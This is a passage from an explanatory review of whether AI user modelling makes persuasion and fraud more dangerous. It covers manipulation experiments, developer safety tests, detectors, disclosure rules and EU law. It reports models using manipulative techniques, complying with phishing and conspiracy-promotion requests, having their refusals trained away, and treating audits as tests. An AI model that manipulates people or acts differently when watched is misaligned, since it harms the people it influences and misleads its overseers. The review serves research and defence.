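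The insiders' accounts support part of the cost argument. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, which are mostly scripted text conversations that a model could take over. Some groups had begun to test whether one worker could handle several victims at once with a model's help, but none of the insiders reported a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model's output. A tailored email may cost three cents to write, but weeks of conversation require far more text. Falling model prices or police raids on the compounds where the workers are held could change this.

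The insiders said that criminals also used personal information to choose whom to spend time on. Workers found out about a target's job, family and investments early on, and their team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Understanding a victim can therefore add to the harm even if it doesn't make any message more persuasive.

Police and industry figures are too coarse to test the argument. Ashraf cites the FBI's complaint centre, which recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Francia and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 data breach report, according to which AI-supported activity plays a growing part in breaches and attacks on people remain a major concern. But some of these reports count complaints and others count confirmed breaches, and Francia and colleagues conclude that the reports can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

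Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of breaches. This suggests that tailored attacks do disproportionate damage, but much of that damage may come from the choice of target, because attackers who tailor by hand will choose the organisations most worth breaking into and try harder to get in. If models make tailoring easy enough to use on everyone, the average tailored email will probably do much less harm than it did in 2023, even if the total harm increases.

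## How to measure whether user modelling adds to the risk

Crime statistics can't show whether fraudsters gain from understanding their victims, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The experiments described so far measured several different things, and people can easily cite a result about one as if it were about another. A model may guess people's ages well without being able to persuade them, or often appeal to fear without frightening anyone.

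### Five quantities

| Quantity | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the user model | Does the model know what this person is like, thinks and wants? | Compare its guesses with the person's own answers |
| Ability to plan | Can it choose words that will change this person's mind? | Give it a target whose beliefs and wants the researchers control |
| Propensity | Does it use manipulative techniques on people? | Count the techniques in its conversations |
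| Added effect | Does it influence people more than the same model without a user model? | Randomly decide which copies get the information |
| Loss | Do people end up worse off than if they had never talked to it? | Compare their money or choices with those of people who didn't |

A high score on one of these doesn't imply a high score on the next. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B identified characters' mental states almost perfectly but usually failed to predict what the characters would do, so it could hardly have planned around their actions.

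A model may refuse to plan even when it can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test that asks the model to run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. A variant with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in a voter-suppression scenario, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Refusals vary by developer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The study recorded only whether a model tried to persuade, so it can't show whether anyone would have been convinced.

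A model that persuades people may still leave them better off. A tailored conversation might persuade someone close to retirement to move her savings into a more stable company, for example, and she may lose nothing by it.

A low score on a planning test doesn't rule out persuasive ability either, so developers can't rely on that test alone. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what a rational bot wanted, yet it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did.

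### The Gemini 3 Pro evaluation

The largest study to measure both propensity and results is Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, one on each topic (public policy, finance and health) in each country.

Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how strongly they supported a proposal, such as letting local police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleep aid that works fast but leaves people groggy and a gentler one that takes 90 minutes.

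The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group read cards that favoured one option, with no AI involved. The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For one of these groups, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques (explicit steering). For the other, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering).

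Afterwards, participants gave their position again. They could then donate part of a bonus to a civic group that shared their final view, stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants about the deception at the end.

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Switched" covers only people who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model presented.

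| Domain and outcome | Cards | Gemini, given only the goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where both versions clearly outperformed the cards on switching and on money. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version told to manipulate switched significantly more people than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on spending.

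These comparisons depend on how persuasive the cards were. Among people who already leaned in the intended direction in finance, 49% became much more convinced after talking to the manipulative version of Gemini, compared with 17% after reading the cards. The odds ratio of 4.76 was the largest in the study. But the policy cards had the same effect on 47% of their readers, and if the finance cards had done as well, the odds ratio would have been only about 1.1. This doesn't prove that the finance cards were poor, because opinions about funds may be harder to strengthen. The health cards were the most effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and their effectiveness may partly explain why Gemini did so badly on health.

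Results also varied by nationality, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less often, but they committed to action more often, so a test that recorded only beliefs would have underestimated Gemini's influence on them.

The money outcomes show that people acted on their new opinions, but not that they lost money by doing so. In the finance task, people who staked an extra $1 were told that it could double, stay the same or fall to 50 cents. If doubling and halving are equally likely, those two outcomes average out to a gain of 25 cents. A model that persuaded people to stake their bonus may therefore have been giving them good advice.

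### Why counting manipulative techniques isn't enough

Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, which included whether people changed their minds, signed a petition or gave money.

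People were less likely to accept Gemini's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to accept it where Gemini maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't show that appeals to fear or guilt backfire, because Gemini may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting.

The finding of no difference between the versions is also imprecise. On policy, the manipulative version switched about 3 or 4 percentage points more people, and the counts are compatible with anything from slightly fewer to about 10 points more. The instructions also differed in more than the number of techniques, because only one version was told not to deceive.

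In health, explicit steering did raise switching, from 41% to 55%. The researchers did not count techniques there, so the increase may have a simpler explanation. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which the researchers think may be due to its built-in caution about medical topics. The manipulative version scored somewhat better on knowledge (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), so its instructions may just have made it better to talk to.

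The counts are uncertain. Another language model did the counting, and it was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts agreed with it on difficult cases only slightly more often than expected by chance. Such errors would make any real connection between a technique and its results look weaker, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

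One small study suggests the opposite. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, showed 120 people AI responses with three strengths of manipulative framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency. Stronger framing was associated with higher scores on an index of vulnerability, which averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral responses. But the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reaction, so an alarming message could raise it without making anyone comply. The participants were also recruited through academic mailing lists and professional communities, and the paper gives the correlation between framing strength and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The study is weak evidence against a result that draws on 3,603 people in the policy experiments alone.

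Propensity is still worth measuring for its own sake, because most people object to attempts to manipulate them, even when the attempts fail. But it can't replace a measurement of harm. The Gemini evaluation also can't show whether user modelling adds to the risk, because the researchers never varied what the model knew about the participants. They list highly personalised manipulation as a topic for future work.

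### A comparison of four profiles

An experiment could isolate the effect of perspective-taking by keeping the model, its goal and its facts the same and changing only its information about the reader. The design below is a proposal based on the weaknesses of the trials described so far.

Participants fill in a questionnaire about a decision, including what they believe, what worries them and what they want. Everyone then chats with an AI for five minutes and reads one persuasive message of fixed length. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

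- **No profile.** The chat is about something unrelated, and the model writes the message knowing nothing about the reader.
- **True profile.** The chat is the same, but the model receives the reader's questionnaire answers.
- **Another person's profile.** The model receives a different participant's answers, presented as the reader's own.
- **Elicited profile.** The model receives no answers but can use the five minutes to ask the reader questions.

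A single message is better than a conversation here, because the untailored model can't learn about the reader from replies.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| True profile and no profile | The full benefit of giving the model accurate information |
| Another's profile and no profile | What looking tailored does when the details are wrong |
| True profile and another's profile | The benefit of accuracy, plus any damage from wrong details |
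| Elicited profile and no profile | Whether the model can find out what it needs and use it |
| True profile and elicited profile | What access to data adds beyond asking |

Leaving out a group can lead to the wrong conclusion, as some invented results show. Each number is the average change in opinion, in points.

| No profile | True profile | Another's profile | Elicited profile | Interpretation |
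|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | Accurate understanding helps, and the model can get it by asking |
| 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 | Accurate understanding helps, but only if someone supplies the data |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 | Looking tailored helps, whether or not the details are right |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Understanding adds nothing, but mistakes do damage |

In the last row, a study that compared only true and false profiles would show a four-point benefit from tailoring when there is none. Most of the personality studies by Matz and colleagues have this weakness. In the third row, a study that compared only a true profile with no profile would give a misleading result, and most of the other trials made only that comparison. Moore and colleagues came close to two of the four groups with their shown and hidden games, but they had no group with false information.

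Asking questions could also make people easier to persuade because the AI seems interested in them. To test this, half of the people who were asked questions could get a message from a second copy of the model that hasn't seen their answers. If that message is as persuasive as one from the model that has seen them, the questions worked by earning goodwill rather than by providing information.

Two strangers will share many answers by chance, so the researchers should record how much of each false profile happens to be true of the participant it is used for. A message based on someone else's answers could reveal private facts about that person, so participants would have to agree to this, or the researchers could use invented profiles with a realistic mix of answers.

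The same trial could measure the other quantities. Before writing, the model could predict some questionnaire answers it hasn't been shown, which would test its accuracy. It could also, before writing, choose between ready-made messages whose effects on different kinds of reader are already known, which would test its planning. Coders could count the manipulative techniques in its messages. Measuring loss would require a decision with a known payoff for each participant, and a fifth group that makes the decision without receiving a message.

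### How many people it takes

Opinions vary a lot between people, so a small average difference is hard to detect. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²,

where *n* is the number of people in each group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *δ* is the true difference. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With an assumed standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the formula gives these numbers:

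| True difference | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |
| 0.43 points | 34,000 |

The last row uses the benefit of tailoring that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in their 2025 trials. Detecting it with all four profiles would take about 136,000 people, nearly twice as many as those trials had. Testing three comparisons instead of one, with a strict correction for the added chance of a false positive, would take about a third more people. Adjusting for people's initial opinions can greatly reduce the number needed. If that halved the standard deviation to 10 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 8,500 people per group.

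A small study that finds no effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose a trial with 250 people per group finds no difference at all between tailored and untailored messages. Its 95% confidence interval would still run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points. If the true benefit were 0.43 points, such a trial would reach statistical significance only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no benefit. With 50 people per group, a trial would fail to detect a true five-point benefit about three times in four.

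Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With 250 people per group, an observed difference must be at least 3.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.43 points, any significant result would overstate it at least eightfold. If journals and news reports favour significant results, the published evidence will make tailoring look much more effective than it is.

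Fraud studies that measure clicks also need large samples. In the German university experiment, the click rates among comparable people were 10.4% and 6.8%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 950 people in each group, but the untailored group had 264.

Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what difference would matter, then report whether their results rule it out. A gain of less than half a point may not justify much alarm in studies of political opinion, but an equally small gain could be profitable for a fraudster who can tailor a message for a few cents.

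### Simulated targets, surveys, field tests and stories

Experiments on people are slow, and researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, which is the outcome that matters most. Akbulut and colleagues say this is why nobody in their study could lose much. The faster or more realistic alternatives can each produce misleading results in different ways.

**Simulated targets** are language models that play the people being persuaded. Researchers can use them to test threats, deception and other behaviour that would be unacceptable with people, because no one gets hurt. They can also try every version of a message on identical copies of the same target. Simulations are useful for finding out what a model will attempt, but even then the measured rates may not match those with people. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative techniques in 64.5% of Gemini's responses to simulated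 participants under explicit steering, compared with 30.3% with people. Under non-explicit steering, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. They think the rates differ probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

Simulations are a much worse guide to persuasion. The simulated participants had instructions on how much they knew and how strongly to resist, so the number who gave in would have depended heavily on what the researchers wrote. Testing the value of a profile on them would be especially misleading. A simulated person consists largely of a written description, so a persuader given that description knows nearly everything about them, whereas a real person's profile leaves out most of that person.

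Tested models may also notice that the situation is artificial. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. If a model manipulates less when it suspects a test, simulations will underestimate how likely it is to manipulate people.

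**Disclosed surveys**, in which people know the phishing emails are fake, raise few ethical problems and can show which details make a message plausible. They also let people explain their reactions, as Francia's participants did. But people who know they are looking at phishing may be more suspicious than usual, or may click more readily because nothing is at stake. The difference in click rates between two kinds of email is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

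In **field tests**, researchers send harmless phishing emails to people who aren't expecting them and record what they actually do. This raises an ethical problem, because participants can't give informed consent to the particular message without spoiling the test. Embarrassment can also harm them, as the silence of the Indiana victims suggests. Researchers have to stop once someone clicks or enters a password, and many people who click would never go on to send money. Comparisons between groups can mislead if the groups contain different kinds of people, as the headline figures from Germany did.

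**Story benchmarks** test whether a model can tell what a character believes or will do. They are cheap to run and harm nobody, and they can reveal that a model fails to track simple beliefs. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can understand real people. Moore and colleagues point out that in most of these tests the model only observes and has no one to influence. They also cite several studies in which models that had passed the classic tests became inconsistent after small changes to the stories. Such models may have learned the usual answers, and even a model that reasons properly about a character hasn't shown that it can find out what a stranger thinks.

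### What developers and the UK institute test

Manipulation is a standard part of Google's safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four areas of possible severe risk, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests for harmful manipulation on experiments like those for Gemini 3 Pro. The company therefore measures models' propensity to manipulate and their influence on real people, but its published study had no group that isolates the effect of a user model.

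Anthropic uses a simulated influence campaign, in which a model gets tools for creating accounts and posting, and has to keep the campaign going for several weeks despite account bans and other obstacles. In one scenario, the model has to reduce turnout for a candidate, and in the other it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with culturally tailored messages. The table shows the median of eight runs at the highest difficulty, all using model variants with reduced safety training.

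| Model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored high enough for the more serious of Anthropic's two risk levels for manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored near the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between very capable models, and Claude had played the targets. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated targets can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief, and says it is developing a more realistic test. Later in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test.

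These scores measure how well a model runs a campaign, which includes a lot of planning and administration. The model tailors the campaign to groups, and no version of the test withholds information about the targets to provide a comparison. A rising score therefore shows that models are becoming more useful to propagandists, but not that better user modelling is the reason.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has come closest to measuring the effect that user modelling adds. Five of its researchers, including Hackenburg, worked on the 2025 persuasion trials, which were large enough to detect a very small benefit from tailoring. When people were recontacted a month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. But the trials concerned political opinions, so they can't show what a user model adds when the aim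 is to get someone's money, or how much the target would lose.

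## Safeguards, and what each one would stop

An attacker needs information about the target, a model that will use it, a conversation in which to persuade, and a target who acts on what they hear. Safeguards exist for each of these, but few block every route to harm. For example, a limit on a chatbot's memory may restrain the company that runs it but not a criminal. The target may stop the criminal by phoning the bank to check a request, though this may not restrain the company.

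### Access to data

A provider can shorten a chatbot's memory, restrict the profiles that operators add, or forbid the model to infer sensitive traits such as health or debt. These limits mainly affect companies that steer their own users. If the woman with the electricity bill mentions in March that she is afraid of being cut off, an assistant without memory can't use that fear to sell her a loan in June. Such limits could also make it harder for a model to learn during training to single out susceptible users, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained needed a cue to recognise them.

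A ban on inference is harder to enforce than a limit on storage. A guess can affect a model's answer even if the model never writes it down, and when Holmov and colleagues edited one trait inside a model, many of its answers about other traits changed too. The provider could instead show users what the system assumes about them and let them correct it, as in the 2024 dashboard experiment. A 50-year-old engineer could then correct a model that assumes she is a young man, but she still wouldn't know how the company uses the guesses that are right.

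None of this hinders a criminal who supplies their own data. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured how much new information each Instagram post gave about its author. Most of the information came from the first few posts, and 10 to 15 were enough for a usable profile. Deleting half of a long posting history therefore protects very little.

### Refusal and detection

Models differ widely in whether they refuse to manipulate people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The standard version of GPT-4o tried to persuade people in 97% of conversations, as often as a version further trained to remove virtually all safeguards. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused.

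Models have also been inconsistent in refusing to help with fraud. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Google's Gemini wrote a phishing email aimed at older people when a reporter openly asked for one. Anthropic told Reuters that its usage policy bans such requests and that it may suspend accounts when it detects them. Requests that aren't openly fraudulent are harder to refuse, because a fake invoice reminder reads much like a real one. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues got commercial models to write their phishing emails despite built-in moderation.

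Detecting a long scam is harder still. A romance fraudster may ask about a sister's wedding, sympathise about a bad day at work and, weeks later, mention an investment. A friend could have written any of these messages. They look suspicious only when read together, because they show a stranger quickly becoming close and then bringing up money. This helps explain why the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the romance-baiting conversations.

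A detector could read the whole conversation, but rereading everything after each new message is expensive. If a conversation has *n* messages of *m* tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), the detector reads

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. For 500 messages of 30 tokens, that is about 3.8 million. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary instead. With a 300-token summary, it would read only 330 tokens per message, or 165,000 in total. The risk is that the summary leaves out a small detail that becomes important later, such as the stranger's excuse for not meeting.

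False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is a scam, and that a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. A provider that suspended every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people. If staff checked each case instead, they would have to read a lot of private messages.

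Providers can't apply these controls to models that people download. They can filter a model's answers and close accounts when it runs on their own computers. But an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can train away its refusals, and the developer can't see the conversations or withdraw access. The attacker may not need the best model, since Czybik and colleagues got 10% of recipients to click with models small enough to run on their own hardware.

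### Limits on what the model says

A provider could also limit how much a model says and how fast. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but the AI was still persuasive, because those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points. Short, slow answers would also frustrate anyone who wanted a full explanation. Phishing emails are already short, so the limits would hardly affect them.

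Requiring accuracy looks more promising. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The table shows how far belief in the conspiracy theory moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Clearly false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
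| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction made the model roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective at debunking them. The number of claims can't easily explain the drop, because the model made about 12 substantive factual claims per conversation with or without the instruction, averaged across promoting and debunking. The three rows come from experiments that recruited their participants separately, so the comparison between them isn't randomised, but the difference is large.

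However, an accuracy rule wouldn't stop someone like Anna, who says only true things and leaves out the rest. An operator who wants to deceive people has no reason to add the instruction, so the provider would have to build it in. And in fraud, the crucial lie is often about who is writing. A model that drafts a payment reminder may have no way to detect that the supplier doesn't exist.

### Labels and disclosure

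On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice protects anyone. Its 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

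| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them little new information, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Labels have not worked on written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written policy messages moved the opinions of 1,601 Americans by 9.74 percentage points on average, and saying who or what had written them did not significantly change that effect.

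Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. It also made them argue back more and judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may have put people off more than the goal itself.

Disclosure has been less effective in commercial settings. In Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The published standard errors are compatible with a true reduction of up to about 12 points, but halving the agent's persuasive effect would have required a reduction of about 17.

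A financial experiment also measured whether people ended up worse off. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants invested a fixed amount *x* per period through one of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. A provider deducts *β* from each payment and a share *α* of the final balance, so the investor ends up with

(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × a factor that depends on the market.

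The market factor is the same for both providers, so which one is better doesn't depend on the market. Suppose the first charges $1 per payment and 10% at the end, and the second charges $5 per payment and 2% at the end. For someone who pays in $100 at a time, the second is better, because 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 and 99 × 0.90 = 89.1. For someone who pays in $30 at a time, the first is better, because 29 × 0.90 = 26.1 and 25 × 0.98 = 24.5.

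When a chatbot promoted the worse provider, investors were 29.3 percentage points less likely to choose the better one than those who had no advice. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosing the bank's financial interest did not detectably weaken this effect. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider, so this was exploitation in the strict sense.

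Perhaps disclosure helps most when people have another basis for deciding. A voter who distrusts a campaign's chatbot can fall back on an existing opinion, but an investor who can't compare the fees has little else to rely on. The political disclosure was also unusually specific, since it quoted the chatbot's instructions, and that may be why it helped more. The experiments differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations.

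Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to disclosure notices, and that a company could describe its purpose misleadingly. They therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure would still not stop criminals, who won't disclose that they are committing fraud.

### Checking a request and slowing it down

The target can confirm a request through a second channel, such as by phoning the colleague who seems to have sent it. This can expose the false identity that made the Indiana and SpearSim messages work, however well the attacker understands the target. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), a focus-group study of 37 people aged 70 to 94, many participants said they already contacted relatives directly when a message seemed suspicious. Others suggested asking a question that only the family could answer.

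Calling back is probably the safer of these checks, because an attacker who has studied the family may know the name of its first dog. Ashraf predicts that attackers will start intercepting these calls with cloned voices, though this is untested. A second channel also gives little protection in a romance scam, because the scammer will answer when the victim calls.

Delaying a payment gives the target time to think or to ask someone. In a survey of 15,110 American consumers, reported in PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*, nearly two-thirds of scam victims paid within 24 hours. Many victims also have doubts they could act on. *Why scams still succeed* (Roberts, 2026) describes research by an Australian bank in which 30% suspected that something was wrong and went ahead anyway.

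These figures make delays look worthwhile, but they don't show how many victims would have used the extra day to change their minds. Someone who has trusted a fraudster for weeks might simply wait. Delays also hold up genuine payments, such as a deposit on a flat. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator acknowledges this in the PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, where it argues for slowing risky transactions but says that the benefits have to be balanced against those of a fast payment system. (APP, or authorised push payment, fraud tricks people into sending the money themselves.)

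Making banks refund victims gives the banks a reason to find the right balance. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* summarises a review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that the UK's mandatory refunds had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. That is about £2,100 in avoided losses per scam prevented. But the rules don't cover cryptocurrency, which romance-baiting victims often use to pay.

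### Training people and warning them

Advice to look for bad spelling is nearly useless against fluent AI-written messages, so training has to teach something else. Most workplace training begins when an employee clicks on a simulated phishing email and sees a page of advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this approach on more than 19,500 employees of a California health system over eight months in 2023, randomly assigning them to one of four kinds of training or to none. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees finished fewer than a quarter of the sessions.

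*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a far better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at a company with more than 1,300 employees. But the whole workforce took part, and the fall appears to be a change over time, not a difference from an untrained group. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, only 1% or 2% of recipients fell for some emails, while 30% fell for others, so switching to emails that were easier to spot could produce a fall of this size without any learning.

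The content of the advice also seems to matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Much of this gap existed because some people are more likely to click in general, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice page also raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

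Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this unwanted effect, while pages that pointed out the clues in the email made it slightly worse. This is probably because the next email has different clues, but people can report it in the same way. These campaigns predate AI-written phishing, but AI should make clues in the text less useful.

People can also practise recognising scams. In *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), participants advised a simulated scam victim and answered quiz questions about the scammer's tactics. These participants recognised scams 8% better than a control group, with no significant loss in recognising genuine messages. But the study divided 150 people among four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

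A larger trial did find such a loss, though it was temporary. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to a 15-minute game about manipulation tactics, to ordinary awareness videos and tips, or to an unrelated game. The tactics game had a moderate effect on scam recognition, which was still detectable 21 days later. Players also became more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback, but this had worn off by then. Participants in both studies knew that they were judging possible scams, which makes a scam easier to recognise than it would be during an unexpected, frightening call.

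An AI assistant could warn people at that moment. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated scam call, in which two groups received different AI alerts and a third received none. Participants judged whether the call was a scam as it went on. But an alert that makes people more suspicious may not be enough, because many victims pay despite their doubts. An alert that offers to call the bank might do more than one that only displays "possible scam". Such an assistant would also have to read or listen to its user's private conversations, so it would collect the kind of data that the limits on access are meant to protect.

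### European law and company thresholds

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if significant harm results or is likely. An assistant that used a customer's inferred poverty to sell ruinous loans could well break the second ban. One that used someone's loneliness to keep them chatting would be a harder case, because loneliness isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities and the harm is difficult to measure.

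The harm requirement also makes it easy to overlook small losses to many people. If a chatbot steers savers into a fund that charges an extra half a percentage point a year, a lump sum invested for 30 years ends up about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been (1 − 0.995³⁰). People could disagree about whether that counts as significant harm, and few savers would notice it. Akbulut and colleagues warn that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

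Political advertising has a stricter transparency rule. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots. If it did, a campaign's chatbot would have to reveal that it was using someone's age or income to choose its arguments.

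The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety chapter, meant for developers of the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they should assess. These assessments can reveal dangerous abilities before release, but the code can't bind fraudsters or developers who haven't signed it.

The leading developers treat this risk differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic also tests for manipulation, using two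 risk levels. Thresholds for severe harm suit mass influence campaigns, but an assistant that costs each of its users a little money could stay well below them.

### Limiting the ability or limiting its use

The ability these safeguards restrict also does a lot of good. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the same chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider. A company that made its model unpersuasive to prevent the 29.3-point loss would also give up this gain. If the model in Costello and colleagues' study had been unpersuasive, participants would have kept more of their false beliefs.

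Making models worse at understanding people would do similar harm. A physics tutor has to work out that a pupil thinks heavy objects fall faster, and a carer's assistant has to notice that "I'm fine" may mean the opposite. In job negotiations studied by Galinsky and colleagues, candidates did better when recruiters tried to understand them. The safety benefit could also be small, since giving models personal information added less than half a percentage point to their persuasiveness in the largest political trials.

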